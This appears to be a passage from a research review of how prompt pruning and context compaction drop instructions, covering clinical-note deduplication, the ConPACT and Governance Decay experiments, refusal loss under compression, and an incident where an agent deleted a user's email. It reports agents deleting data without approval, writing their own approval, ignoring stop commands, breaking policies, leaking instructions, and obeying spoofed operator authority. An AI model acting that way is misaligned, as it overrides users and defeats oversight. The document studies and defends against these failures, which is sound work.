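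In the prediction tests, a classifier that used the pruned notes ranked women by their risk of heavy bleeding about as well as before (0.751 against 0.747, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, it caught 53% of the cases instead of 59%, while a larger share of its alarms were correct, probably because the level of risk at which it raised an alarm had shifted. When the researchers lowered TRACE's minimum match to 25 characters, TRACE deleted more text, yet the classifier caught 62% of cases. When they raised the minimum to 75 characters, TRACE deleted less and the classifier caught only 48%. For readmissions, pruning raised the share of cases the classifiers caught by about five percentage points.

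These classifiers read only the latest 32,000 tokens of each record. Deleting repeated text makes room for older notes, and the information in them may have made up for what was lost. Overall risk also depends on many facts, so the loss of any one is hard to see.

Repeated text may do little harm in the first place. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) added copied or template text to 300 hospital records until it made up half of each record, and a model's summaries of them stayed about as good. Inserting AI-written summaries at the same places made the model's summaries slightly worse. A program that looks for matching text will mostly miss this kind of repetition, because the AI rewords what it repeats. The usual scores again did not reflect changes to single facts. When Liu and colleagues planted a diagnosis that the record did not support, it reappeared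 in 16% to 25% of the main model's summaries, but the scores did not detectably change.

### What the physicians judged

Two physicians reviewed passages from 100 notes without knowing how the researchers had selected them. They saw 150 passages that each part of TRACE had marked as template text and 150 random ones. They judged whether each passage came from a template, the note's author, or automatically imported data, or whether its source was unclear.

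| Share of the text that the note's author had written | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|
| First part of TRACE | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| Second part of TRACE | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Random passages | 14.9% | 24.4% |

TRACE avoids most of what clinicians write themselves, but the physicians disagreed considerably about how much it marks by mistake. Even a small error rate affects a lot of text, because TRACE marked roughly 170,000 characters per patient as template text in the sample of 1,000 patients. At the rates in the table, it would have deleted between about 500 and 11,000 characters of clinicians' own writing from the average record, though some of this text may also appear elsewhere.

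The physicians did not judge whether the deleted text mattered. Text from a template can still be vital, such as a standard line about a latex allergy that a doctor selects from a menu. The physicians also did not review the detection of copied text, although it accounts for most of what TRACE flags. Cahoon and colleagues explain that they had no reliable reference to check it against, and that mistakes matter less when one copy stays in the record.

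The review was also too small to detect rare losses. Even if the physicians had searched all 100 notes for missing critical facts and found none, TRACE could still have been removing critical facts from about 3% of notes. If it removed them from only one note in 1,000, 5,300 of the 5.3 million notes would be affected.

### How removing duplicates can fail

Removing a copied passage is still safer in principle than deleting tokens, because an intact copy remains. It can also correct the record. Lee and colleagues watched a resident discover that a note still listed a feeding tube that had been removed, because the resident had copied the previous day's text. The plan further down the same note was correct. If the copied passage were long enough for TRACE to detect, TRACE would delete it from the new note and keep the plan. The original passage would remain in the previous day's note, where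 it was accurate.

Cahoon and colleagues did not test any of the following failures separately. A failure would affect their results only if it changed an extracted detail or a prediction.

A copied passage may differ from the original by one important word. Suppose a note reads: "She has atrial fibrillation and a previous stroke and continues to take warfarin 5 mg every evening, with weekly blood tests at the anticoagulation clinic." The next doctor copies the sentence and changes 5 to 3. As described, the first part of TRACE would delete the text on both sides of the number, because each side is more than 50 characters long and matches the earlier note. Only the "3" would remain from the new sentence, and the only complete sentence, in the earlier note, would give the old dose. The second part of TRACE compares whole sentences, so it would keep both versions.

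Repetition can also carry information. If a nurse records for five days, in the same words, that a wound is red and draining, TRACE keeps only the first entry. A model then can't tell whether the wound healed on the second day or was still draining on the fifth. Repetition may also affect how much weight a model gives a statement. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models tend to treat repeated evidence as agreement between sources, while *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) found that this influence has a limit and is sometimes absent. Removing repeats could therefore make a model give less weight to a copied mistake or to a genuine warning.

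Weng and colleagues avoid this choice by separating repeated sentences from new ones and giving a model both, as two inputs. In estimates from past intensive-care data, this led to better choices of ventilator settings than unseparated notes did. But their system turns the text into vectors, so it does not produce a shorter prompt that a language model could read.

Keeping only the first copy of a repeated sentence can make an outdated instruction appear to be the latest. Suppose a doctor writes on Monday, "Aspirin is on hold because of the bleeding risk before surgery". On Tuesday another doctor restarts it, and on Thursday a third stops it again and reuses Monday's sentence. TRACE would delete Thursday's copy, so the record would end with aspirin restarted. Keeping the last copy would fix this case but hide when the doctors first stopped the drug.

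Deleting a copy also deletes its date and author. When a specialist examines a patient and then copies a junior doctor's finding, the copy may be the only sign that a second person confirmed it. It may equally be a sign of haste, and a reader of the pruned record can't investigate which.

The age of the surviving copy also matters, because many clinical systems give a model only the most recent notes (*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, 2026). If a doctor recorded a drug reaction in 2015 and colleagues copied it into every later note, TRACE would keep only the 2015 entry. A system that then selects the latest notes would never show the reaction to the model, even though it is still in the record. The prediction tests combined these two steps, but the researchers did not check which old facts fell outside the 32,000 tokens.

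## Experiments on instructions, prohibitions and refusals

Researchers test whether instructions survive shortening by giving a model a rule, shortening the history that contains it, and checking whether the model still follows the rule. Most have used compaction rather than token pruning.

### An agent told to wait

Wang and colleagues modelled their first experiment on a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's messages. The agent in the experiment ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and could list, read, send and delete emails in a simulated inbox of 460. The user asked it to go through the inbox and suggest what to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". This instruction was the only safeguard against deletion.

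The inbox contained about 157,000 tokens. Once a session passed 100,000, the model summarised it, and the agent continued from the summary after a scripted message such as "Keep going." No message gave permission to delete anything. Across the 100 sessions, the agent deleted no emails before the summary, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary had lost the instruction. One summary had also changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten.

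The 100 sessions are not fully independent, because Wang and colleagues made 20 summaries and continued each one five times with different messages. Judging by their figures, five summaries kept the instruction and 15 lost it. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) that started from a summary without the instruction, and in two of the 25 (8%) that started from a summary with it. The difference is large, but they did not compare these sessions with equally long ones that had no compaction, so some of the deletions might have happened anyway.

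The summary prompt, taken from a coding agent called Pi, included a heading for the user's constraints and preferences, which makes the loss more surprising. Repeating the instruction immediately after compaction helped, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Sometimes it wrote its own approval, and in other cases it asked the user for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

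### The ConPACT tests

To measure such losses more widely, Wang and colleagues built a set of tests called ConPACT. They wrote 15 standing instructions and inserted each into 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens, normally as part of the first user message. This gave 750 cases for each of three scenarios: chats with a user, sessions of an agent using tools, and long research tasks.

Only about a third of the instructions, such as "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form," would prevent harm. Others are requests for metric units or bullet points. One is an instruction to run commands without asking for confirmation, so losing it would make the agent more cautious.

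GPT-5.4 judged whether a reader could still find the instruction in the shortened history. Its judgments matched a human judge's on all 50 cases that both assessed. The table shows the share of instructions that survived. "Anthropic" and "Pi" are the two prompts used to request a summary, and only the Pi prompt includes an explicit request for the user's constraints.

| Method | Agent sessions | Research tasks | Chats |
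|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the five latest turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, limited to 500 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, Anthropic | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

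Wang and colleagues report the average of these 24 results, 17%, but the results vary widely. The open-weight summarisers averaged about 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini about 50%, even though its histories were more than twice as long (220,000 tokens, with up to 300 cases per scenario). Stronger models may do better still, but this is uncertain because GPT-5.4-mini's result fell from 98% on research tasks to 7% on chats with the same prompt.

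The chats are also the least realistic scenario. Each combines about 128 separate conversations, chosen for similar topics, to reach the required length. A summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as no longer in force. The research tasks in the 100,000-token tests did not have this problem, but most methods still lost at least four in five of their instructions.

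Whether an instruction survives in the text is not the same as whether the model obeys it. Wang and colleagues tested compliance by making a request to which the instruction applied and offering gpt-oss-120b two responses, only one of which obeyed it. They then calculated what they call effective retention:

effective retention = (C − N) / (U − N)

C is the compliance rate with the compacted history, N is the rate with a full history that never contained the instruction, and U is the rate when the researchers add the instruction after the summary. A score of 1 means compliance was as high after compaction as with a fresh reminder, and 0 means it was the same as if the instruction had never been given.

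Choosing between two options is easier than acting, so a further test let the model respond freely and call tools in agent sessions. This test used six of the 15 instructions. The free-response scores exclude replies too unclear to judge.

| What the model received | Two options | Free response |
|---|---|---|
| Full history without the instruction | 43.3% | 27.8% |
| Full history with the instruction | 66.0% | 73.4% |
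| Compacted history | 49.3% | 31.8% |
| Compacted history, instruction added at the end | 97.0% | 99.7% |

For free responses, effective retention is (31.8 − 27.8) / (99.7 − 27.8), or about 6%. The full history scores 63% on the same scale, because the model often failed to follow an instruction at the start of 100,000 tokens. Compaction therefore accounts for about 42 of the 68 points of compliance that separate the compacted history from a fresh reminder.

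With other models, the unshortened history was an even worse baseline. When Qwen3 30B chose between the two options, it complied 45.7% of the time with the full history and 44.5% when the history had never contained the instruction, so the instruction made almost no difference. After compaction it complied 59.8% of the time, even though the summaries kept only a minority of the instructions.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports that Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of responses at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, even though nothing had been deleted from the history. The model always included an incident number that the same policy required. Gemma 4 31B almost never broke the rules. The study used formatting rules as stand-ins for security rules because a program can check them exactly, and it did not test whether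 bans on disclosing passwords fade at the same rate. An experiment on compaction needs a control that keeps the full history to separate this fading from the effects of deletion.

### The result for LLMLingua-2

LLMLingua-2 is the only method in ConPACT that deletes individual tokens, and it preserved none of the 2,250 planted instructions. This is the most direct result on token pruning and standing instructions, but the test conditions were extreme. Wang and colleagues had LLMLingua-2 compress histories of about 100,000 tokens to at most 500, a retention ratio of 0.005. Pan and colleagues designed the method for ratios between 0.2 and 0.5 and tested it mainly on far shorter texts.

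At a ratio of 0.005, a compressor that deleted words evenly would keep about one word for every 18 copies of the instruction about phone numbers. For that instruction to survive, "don't", "write", "phone" and "number" would all have to rank in the top 0.5% of words in the history. The classifier was trained on council meetings, which gives no reason to expect it to rank them so high.

Wang and colleagues chose the limit to make the comparison fair, because LLMLingua-2's default setting would have returned more than 10,000 tokens, while the open-weight summarisers produced between about 350 and 860. At similar lengths, the summarisers, which rewrite the text, preserved some instructions, while LLMLingua-2, which deletes tokens, preserved none. This result is useful to developers who might replace a summariser with LLMLingua-2 in long agent sessions.

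It does not show how many instructions LLMLingua-2 loses at a ratio of 0.2 or 0.5, where most of an instruction's words could survive. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) suggests that the ratio matters a great deal. With LLMLingua-2 at 0.5, models answered 15% of short benchmark questions correctly. At 0.8, the one model tested answered 45% correctly, and the paper attributes the low accuracy at 0.5 to the ratio rather than the method. But short questions contain few unnecessary words, and *CAVEWOMAN* notes that LLMLingua-2 was not designed for them. Running ConPACT's instructions through LLMLingua-2 at its normal ratios and recording which words survive would fill this gap.

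### Length, position and wording

Compaction loses fewer instructions when the history is shorter. In agent sessions, the best results were near 90% with a history of 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as it grew to 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so longer histories were compressed more. Compacting earlier would therefore preserve more instructions each time, but it would also mean compacting more often, and Wang and colleagues did not test which effect is larger over a whole session.

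Survival also depended on where an instruction appeared. With Pi's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of instructions from the first message of an agent session, where people are likely to set ground rules, 57% from the middle, and 80% from the latest message. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the request for a summary, which comes at the end of the history. When they halved the history, survival rose to 59% for the first message but only to 81% for the latest. Man and colleagues found the opposite tendency when models shortened documents, where earlier evidence survived more often.

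Emphasizing an instruction helped somewhat. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9% of plainly worded instructions in agent sessions. It kept 19% when the instruction began with "For the rest of this session", 22% when the user called it an important constraint, and 24% with both. In the chats, repeating an instruction helped most over the first ten repetitions and added little after about 30, though few users would repeat themselves even ten times.

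Improving the summary prompt helped more. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt asking the model to preserve every lasting constraint set by the user. This raised the share of instructions kept in the chats from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3 30B, though most were still lost.

### Instructions that people had already written

Planted instructions might be unusually easy to lose because they have little connection with the text around them. Wang and colleagues therefore also collected 126 instructions from real GitHub issues (requests for changes to software), along with the logs of coding agents that had worked on those issues. One instruction was to ignore certain error messages. No method kept more than 28.6% of these instructions.

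Most methods still did better than they had with planted instructions. Keeping only the five latest turns preserved 17.5% of the instructions, compared with almost none of the planted ones, because some agents had repeated the instruction in their later messages. LLMLingua-2, under the same 500-token limit, kept one of the 126.

Losing these instructions seemed to do less harm. With LLMLingua-2's output, gpt-oss-120b still chose the compliant option 80% of the time, compared with 98% when the researchers added the instruction afterwards. Many of the instructions may have asked for what a competent programmer would do anyway, or the wrong option may have been easy to spot. Either way, counting lost instructions overstates how many decisions changed.

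There is some evidence that compaction drops rules more often than goals. Salle and colleagues found that, in real coding sessions, compaction dropped rules about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

### Storing instructions separately

Wang and colleagues' own remedy stores lasting instructions separately, so that the summariser does not decide whether to keep them. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message as it arrives for an instruction meant to last. If it finds one, it writes the instruction in one sentence on a separate list. Compaction does not change the list, and the system adds it after each summary.

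This extractor recorded 94% of the instructions in agent sessions, 95% in research tasks and 90% in chats. Compliance in the two-option test rose from about 54% to 93–96%, close to the level reached with a fresh reminder. Reading the user's messages took at most about 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history.

The extractor was weakest on instructions about actions, such as asking before sending an email. It recorded 88% of these on average and 83% in the chats. By default, the planted instructions began with "For the rest of this session", which is the kind of cue the extractor looks for. An instruction like the one in the inbox experiment has no such cue, and the extractor is told to discard uncertain cases.

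The extractor reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a company policy that the agent had opened as a file. It also never removes anything from the list, so if a user forbids deletions and later allows them, the ban stays. The scores measure how many planted instructions reached the list, but not how often the extractor turns a passing request into a permanent rule.

### Company policies and safety norms

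A rule matters more when the model has no other reason to follow it. Chen (2026) tested this in *Governance Decay* with nine rules and seven models from different developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In each session, the agent received a rule, worked through several harmless tasks, and then got a request it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked the resulting action, for example whether an email was addressed to someone outside the company. No actions were carried out.

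No model broke a rule when it had the full history. After one round of compaction, the violation rate rose to 30%, about two thirds of the 47% rate among agents that never received the rule. The study ran 1,323 episodes across seven conditions, with 189 episodes each for the full-history and compaction conditions.

After compaction, violation rates ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59% for both DeepSeek and Kimi-K2.5. DeepSeek's rate was 37% when it was given no rule, and Chen argues that compacting a policy can be worse than never stating it. But each condition had 27 episodes, so the difference is between 16 violations and 10, which could easily be chance.

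Five of the nine rules are organisational policies, which forbid actions that would be normal elsewhere. The other four are safety norms that models often follow without being told. The counts in the table are calculated from Chen's percentages, with 21 episodes per rule.

| Rule | Group | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Policy | 14 of 21 |
| Send no email outside the company | Policy | 13 of 21 |
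| Do not send status reports by email | Policy | 9 of 21 |
| Spend no more than $100 | Policy | 9 of 21 |
| Change databases only in the approved region | Policy | 7 of 21 |
| Do not delete production data | Safety norm | 3 of 21 |
| Do not read a secret access key | Safety norm | 2 of 21 |
| Do not disclose a social security number | Safety norm | 0 of 21 |
| Do not disable security logging | Safety norm | 0 of 21 |

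On average, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for policies and by 6 for safety norms. This is probably because the models were already trained to refuse some harmful actions, whereas a policy such as a spending limit exists only in the prompt. A system that has lost its employer's rules could therefore still pass a safety test that covers only obviously harmful actions. Five violations of safety norms are too few to rank the four norms, but they show that training does not fully replace an instruction.

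Chen also has better evidence than the inbox experiment that deletion causes the violations. For five models, an independent model judged the shortened histories. Agents using those five models never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where it survived, but broke it in 38% of the 315 episodes where it was missing. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule in a full history of 5,900 tokens, broke it 60% of the time when Chen removed the rule from a summary, and obeyed it again when Chen put it back. This rules out length as the explanation, at least for GLM-5.1 and histories of that size.

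In another test, three agents broke the rules in 7% to 13% of episodes when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary. When DeepSeek wrote it, the rate ranged from 33% for Claude to 93% for DeepSeek itself. Chen concludes that the summariser causes the failure and the agent does not. The summariser clearly matters, but the wide range with DeepSeek's summaries shows that the agent matters too.

The size of the effect depends on how short the summary has to be. As Chen tightened the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Few developers would reduce a session to 15 words, which is barely enough to state the rule. Chen chose a tight limit for the main tests to make the rule compete for space, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. But long sessions may be compacted many times, and violations rose to 78% after four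 rounds.

Other ways of shortening the history also lost rules. In one comparison, keeping only recent messages led to violations in 38% of episodes, and summaries led to violations in 26%. A method that kept the oldest and newest messages led to none, but the rule was in an early message, and the method would not give the same protection to a rule from the middle of a session. The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule came from. Compaction caused no violations when the rule was in the system message, which holds the operator's instructions and which the software left intact. It raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction and by 33 when it was a policy returned by a tool.

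Violation rates were higher still in software that developers use to build agents. With DeepSeek as the agent, they reached 65% in LangGraph, 95% with LangMem's summariser, and 100% with a component of AutoGen that keeps only recent messages, each over 20 episodes. The problem is therefore not confined to Chen's own program, although these sessions were also artificial.

Chen also found that someone who can plant text in the material an agent reads can make the loss of a rule more likely.

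### Pinning a rule in place

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, stores the exact wording of a rule outside the history, reinserts it after every compaction, and checks that the new history still contains it. The pinned text averages about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. With pinning, there were no violations in 189 episodes, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1.6%.

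The pinned rules did not make agents refuse legitimate requests. Chen gave three models 84 requests that resembled the forbidden ones but were allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company. The models completed 99% of these when the rule was pinned and 90% when it was in an ordinary full history. Adding 15 irrelevant rules to the pinned text caused no violations.

Even with pinning, violations rose to 17%, or about ten of 60 episodes, when recent messages falsely claimed the operator's authority to withdraw the rule. The rate fell to 10%, or six episodes, when the pinned text was labelled as something no message could override, but a difference of four episodes could be due to chance. Chen argues that a complete solution needs a separate channel for the operator, because a model cannot reliably tell from text alone who wrote it.

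The other stated limitation is that the system can pin only rules that can be quoted, not expectations that a user never puts into words. It must also recognise an explicit rule as one before storing it, and Wang and colleagues' extractor makes most of its errors at this step.

### Deleting stored tokens

The experiment closest to pruning tokens from a prohibition deletes them at a later stage. As a model processes a prompt, it stores two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which it uses to generate its response. Discarding some of these pairs saves memory. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five ways to choose which pairs to discard, using Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B.

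The researchers put two instructions in the system message. The first told the model not to reveal its instructions, and the second set a task requirement, such as the form of the answer. They then discarded a growing share of the stored pairs and asked the model either to do the task or to reveal its instructions. With several methods, the model still met the task requirement well but increasingly revealed its instructions, so a developer who checked only the task would have missed the problem.

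Position was part of the reason, as most of the methods discarded more of the first instruction than of the second. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order, the task requirement suffered more and the prohibition less, though the results did not simply swap. One method cut both instructions almost equally but still performed badly because it removed the wrong tokens from each.

Keeping a list of important words from the prohibition, or discarding the same share of each instruction, reduced the leaks without lowering the total number of tokens discarded. Both methods could also apply to input pruning, with the compressor setting a separate budget for each instruction. In these experiments, however, the model had read the whole prompt before anything was removed, so the remaining vectors could carry traces of the missing words. Input pruning leaves no such traces, so the same deletions could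 do more harm.

At very high rates of deletion, the leaks decreased again because the model no longer had the text it would have revealed, not because the prohibition had recovered. A safety score can therefore improve because a model has become less capable.

### Refusals

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from training, so deleting prompt text cannot remove it as it can remove a spending limit written in the prompt. Compression can still weaken this tendency by changing the form of the request the model receives. Nguyen and Lin tested this by using two soft-compression methods, ICAE and ARC-Encoder, to turn 156 harmful requests into vectors. A second model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

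| Model and method | Refused as text | Refused as vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Encoder | 96% | 37% |
| Llama 2 7B, ICAE | 97% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2, ICAE | 63% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, ARC-Encoder | 21% | 9% |

Refusals also fell for every model on two public collections of harmful requests, by varying amounts. Llama 3.1's refusal rate dropped from 93% to 70% on one and from 84% to 48% on the other. In the published examples, the replies addressed the request directly, so pruning had evidently preserved its meaning. The judge counted every reply that was not a refusal, even if it was useless, so the figures do not measure how much usable harmful advice the models gave.

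To find the cause, Nguyen and Lin looked at activity inside the two models that used ICAE. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to tell refused requests from the others. The classifier's weights define a direction, and the further the activity for a request lies in that direction, the more the request resembles those the model refuses. Harmful requests scored high when given as text, but when given as vectors they scored about the same as requests the model accepts.

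Adding a correction to the vectors restored many refusals. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the refusal rate on one public collection rose from 20% with compression alone to up to 81%, compared with 63% for the original text. A gate that applied the correction mainly to vectors with harmful content kept refusals of safe requests near zero. The correction works only for methods that produce a fixed number of vectors, so it cannot be used with ARC-Encoder, the method behind Llama 3.1's large drop.

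These results are weak evidence about ordinary pruning, because Nguyen and Lin compressed whole requests as a stress test and deleted no tokens. A pruned request still consists of tokens, and the model learned to refuse requests in that form.

Models that accept images convert each picture into tokens, and pruning can remove the ones that seem unimportant. In *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) removed 75% of the image tokens from inputs designed to obtain harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model. The model complied with 54% of the inputs before pruning and 60% to 63% after, depending on which of six methods ranked the tokens by importance. Pruning lowered its scores on ordinary tasks by at most about three points.

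Random deletion of the same share left harmful compliance at 53%, so the choice of tokens mattered more than the number. The researchers attribute this to the ranking methods removing mostly background, which normally dilutes the model's attention to harmful content in a picture. They also tested two models that merge the image into a few learned vectors, and these complied with harmful requests less often than the original, at 47% and 32%. Nguyen and Lin found the reverse for text, but these two models were trained separately, which could account for the difference. The experiments reduced image input, so they don't show how pruning text affects refusals.

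Pruning can also be used to make a harmful request easier to recognise. In *SecurityLingua*, Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier of the same kind as LLMLingua-2 on about 221,000 harmless and harmful prompts to keep the words that express what the user wants. If someone hides a harmful request inside a long story, the classifier should drop the story and keep the request. The system then adds this short version to the operator's instructions as a description of what the user is asking for.

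The average success rate of a standard set of attacks on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell from 35% to 1%. GPT-4 refused none of the questions in four ordinary benchmarks, and its average score rose from 69.7 to 72.0. Those benchmarks consist of exam and maths questions, so they do not test whether GPT-4 would refuse legitimate requests that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose. All three models are old by current standards.

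When the original LLMLingua-2 processed one of the harmful prompts, it gave high scores to words from the surrounding story. The same type of classifier can therefore highlight or overlook a danger, depending on what it was trained to keep. SecurityLingua leaves the original prompt intact and adds an average of 32 tokens, so it does not reduce input costs. If a developer sent only the short version, the model would not receive anything the classifier had marked as irrelevant to the user's intention.

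## Incidents and records from systems in use

### An inbox at Meta

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, reported that an AI agent had begun deleting her email although she had told it to wait. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that carries out tasks on a user's computer. She ran it on a Mac mini and sent it instructions from her phone. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

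Her screenshots show the agent running commands to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., she asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop. It continued until she ran to the computer and ended its processes. When she questioned it afterwards, the agent wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, according to Landymore, in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. Some retellings go further, including that of a conference speaker quoted by Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, who said the agent had deleted "her entire inbox".

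The screenshots are good evidence of what the agent did, but the explanation is Yue's own. She wrote that the same routine had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. As Willison describes them, the screenshots contain commands and messages but not the summary that replaced the earlier history, so outsiders can't check whether the instruction was missing from it.

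Another possible cause is a leftover instruction to "be proactive", which could have encouraged the agent to act without approval. Before the incident she had deleted every such instruction she could find in the agent's settings files, but she later wrote, "Maybe I missed something", in a post quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

The agent also told her that it remembered her instruction and had violated it, which seems to conflict with the idea that compaction had removed the instruction. But she had just asked whether it remembered being told not to act, so it could have agreed without any record of the original message.

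Compaction doesn't easily explain the ignored stop commands either, because those messages were new. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers pointed out a built-in command, the single word "stop". Yue's messages contained other words, so they may not have triggered it.

Her account is still plausible. Wang and colleagues later reproduced the same kind of failure in a simulated inbox, which shows that compaction can cause it but not that it did in her case. If she was right, her weeks of successful testing offered little protection, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

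### Rules lost by coding agents

Compaction is common in some widely used products. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 13 million sessions with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Sessions that needed compaction accounted for 44.2% of all tokens processed, and the median compaction removed 72.8% of the existing context.

In October 2026 Salle and colleagues published a study of what stronger models lose through compaction. They ran agents on long tasks, such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch, and varied the number of tokens that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000. The threshold made no meaningful difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can each read about a million tokens at once. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller limit, did worse at reproducing papers when compaction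 came early. It scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

The programming task had three rules: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of them, although the summary prompt included an instruction to list constraints that should persist. An average of 1.93 were missing by the tenth compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

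| Model | Compactions per run at the lowest threshold | Rules missing per summary, out of three | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.7 | 2.73 | 80% |

Differences between models may explain part of the rise in losses over successive compactions. Claude Opus 4.6 kept the most rules but compacted least often, so the averages for late compactions come mainly from the two models that lost more. A person also checked 110 of the summaries. In most disagreements, the automated judge had counted a rule as present and the person had not, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

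Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, in which users had given 269 instructions that still applied when compaction occurred. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. With a second judge, from a different developer, the overall loss was higher, at 24.5%, but the broad pattern was the same.

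Salle and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can recover most of what it needs for the task by rereading its files. A half-built program shows what the agent was building, but not that the user wanted to review each stage or that a certain folder was off limits. They suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without such rules but may do so incorrectly.

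The study has much weaker evidence that these losses changed what agents did. On the programming task, agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the summaries that omitted it and 0.3% of those that kept it. In the real sessions, they violated seven of the 24 lost instructions that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Chance could explain either difference. Another 24 lost instructions never became relevant. Compaction also can't explain most of the cheating by Claude Opus 4.6, because in ten of the 12 runs in which it broke a rule, it first did so before any compaction.

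Chen found a far larger effect in controlled tests, where each session ended with a request that the rule forbade. In ordinary work such a request may never come up, so an agent can lose a rule and still go a long time without breaking it.

### A trial at the UK environment department

In January and February 2025, the British Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) tested token pruning for its own use. Defra's *Token optimisation* describes the trial, which aimed to cut input tokens by 20% to 60% without lowering answer quality. The department compared LLMLingua-2 with "caveman" compression, which in this trial meant removing articles, prepositions and other stopwords.

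The simpler method did slightly better. Its answers scored 0.54 on METEOR, a measure of shared wording that can give credit for synonyms, compared with 0.47 for LLMLingua-2. The BERTScores were almost identical, at 0.88 and 0.87. LLMLingua-2 removed slightly more text, so the compressed prompts were not equal in length. The test used only ten prompts, all run on GPT-4, so the ranking is not reliable.

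Both methods gave better results when the department compressed only the material between the system instructions and the user's question, an arrangement it called the "Oreo" structure. The department's account does not say whether the total reduction stayed the same, so part of the gain may come from deleting less. The structure does not protect an allergy listed in an attached record or a prohibition stated earlier in a chat, and neither does LLMLingua's larger allowance for instructions.

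GPT-4 also wrote longer answers to the compressed prompts, which offset part of the saving. Defra suggests that models compensate for unclear input by writing more, and advises measuring input and output tokens together.

### When pruning saves money or time

Longer answers matter because output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens. Suppose a prompt has I tokens and its answer has O tokens, an output token costs ρ times as much as an input token, and the compressor keeps a share r of the prompt. Leaving aside caching discounts and the cost of running the compressor, pruning loses money if the answer grows by a fraction greater than:

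(1 − r) · I / (ρ · O)

*Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* derives an equivalent limit. If half the prompt is removed, the answer is twice as long as the original prompt, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, then the saving is cancelled once the answer grows by more than 5%. With a 78,000-token patient record and a 500-token answer, the answer could grow to 16 times its length before pruning lost money.

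In *CAVEWOMAN*'s tests on short prompts, a filter that removed articles, prepositions and words such as "must" saved about 15 input tokens per question. GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave answers that were 10 to 18 tokens longer, and their costs rose by 3% to 15%. GPT-4o's cost fell by 2.6%.

The production trial used real instructions from a company's system of agents, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cutting the instructions to half their length lowered the average cost by 27.9%. The average prompt fell from 107 tokens to 61, and the average answer from 916 to 664. At the prices given in the study, the shorter answers account for about 96% of the saving. Cutting the instructions to a fifth of their length raised the average cost by 1.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

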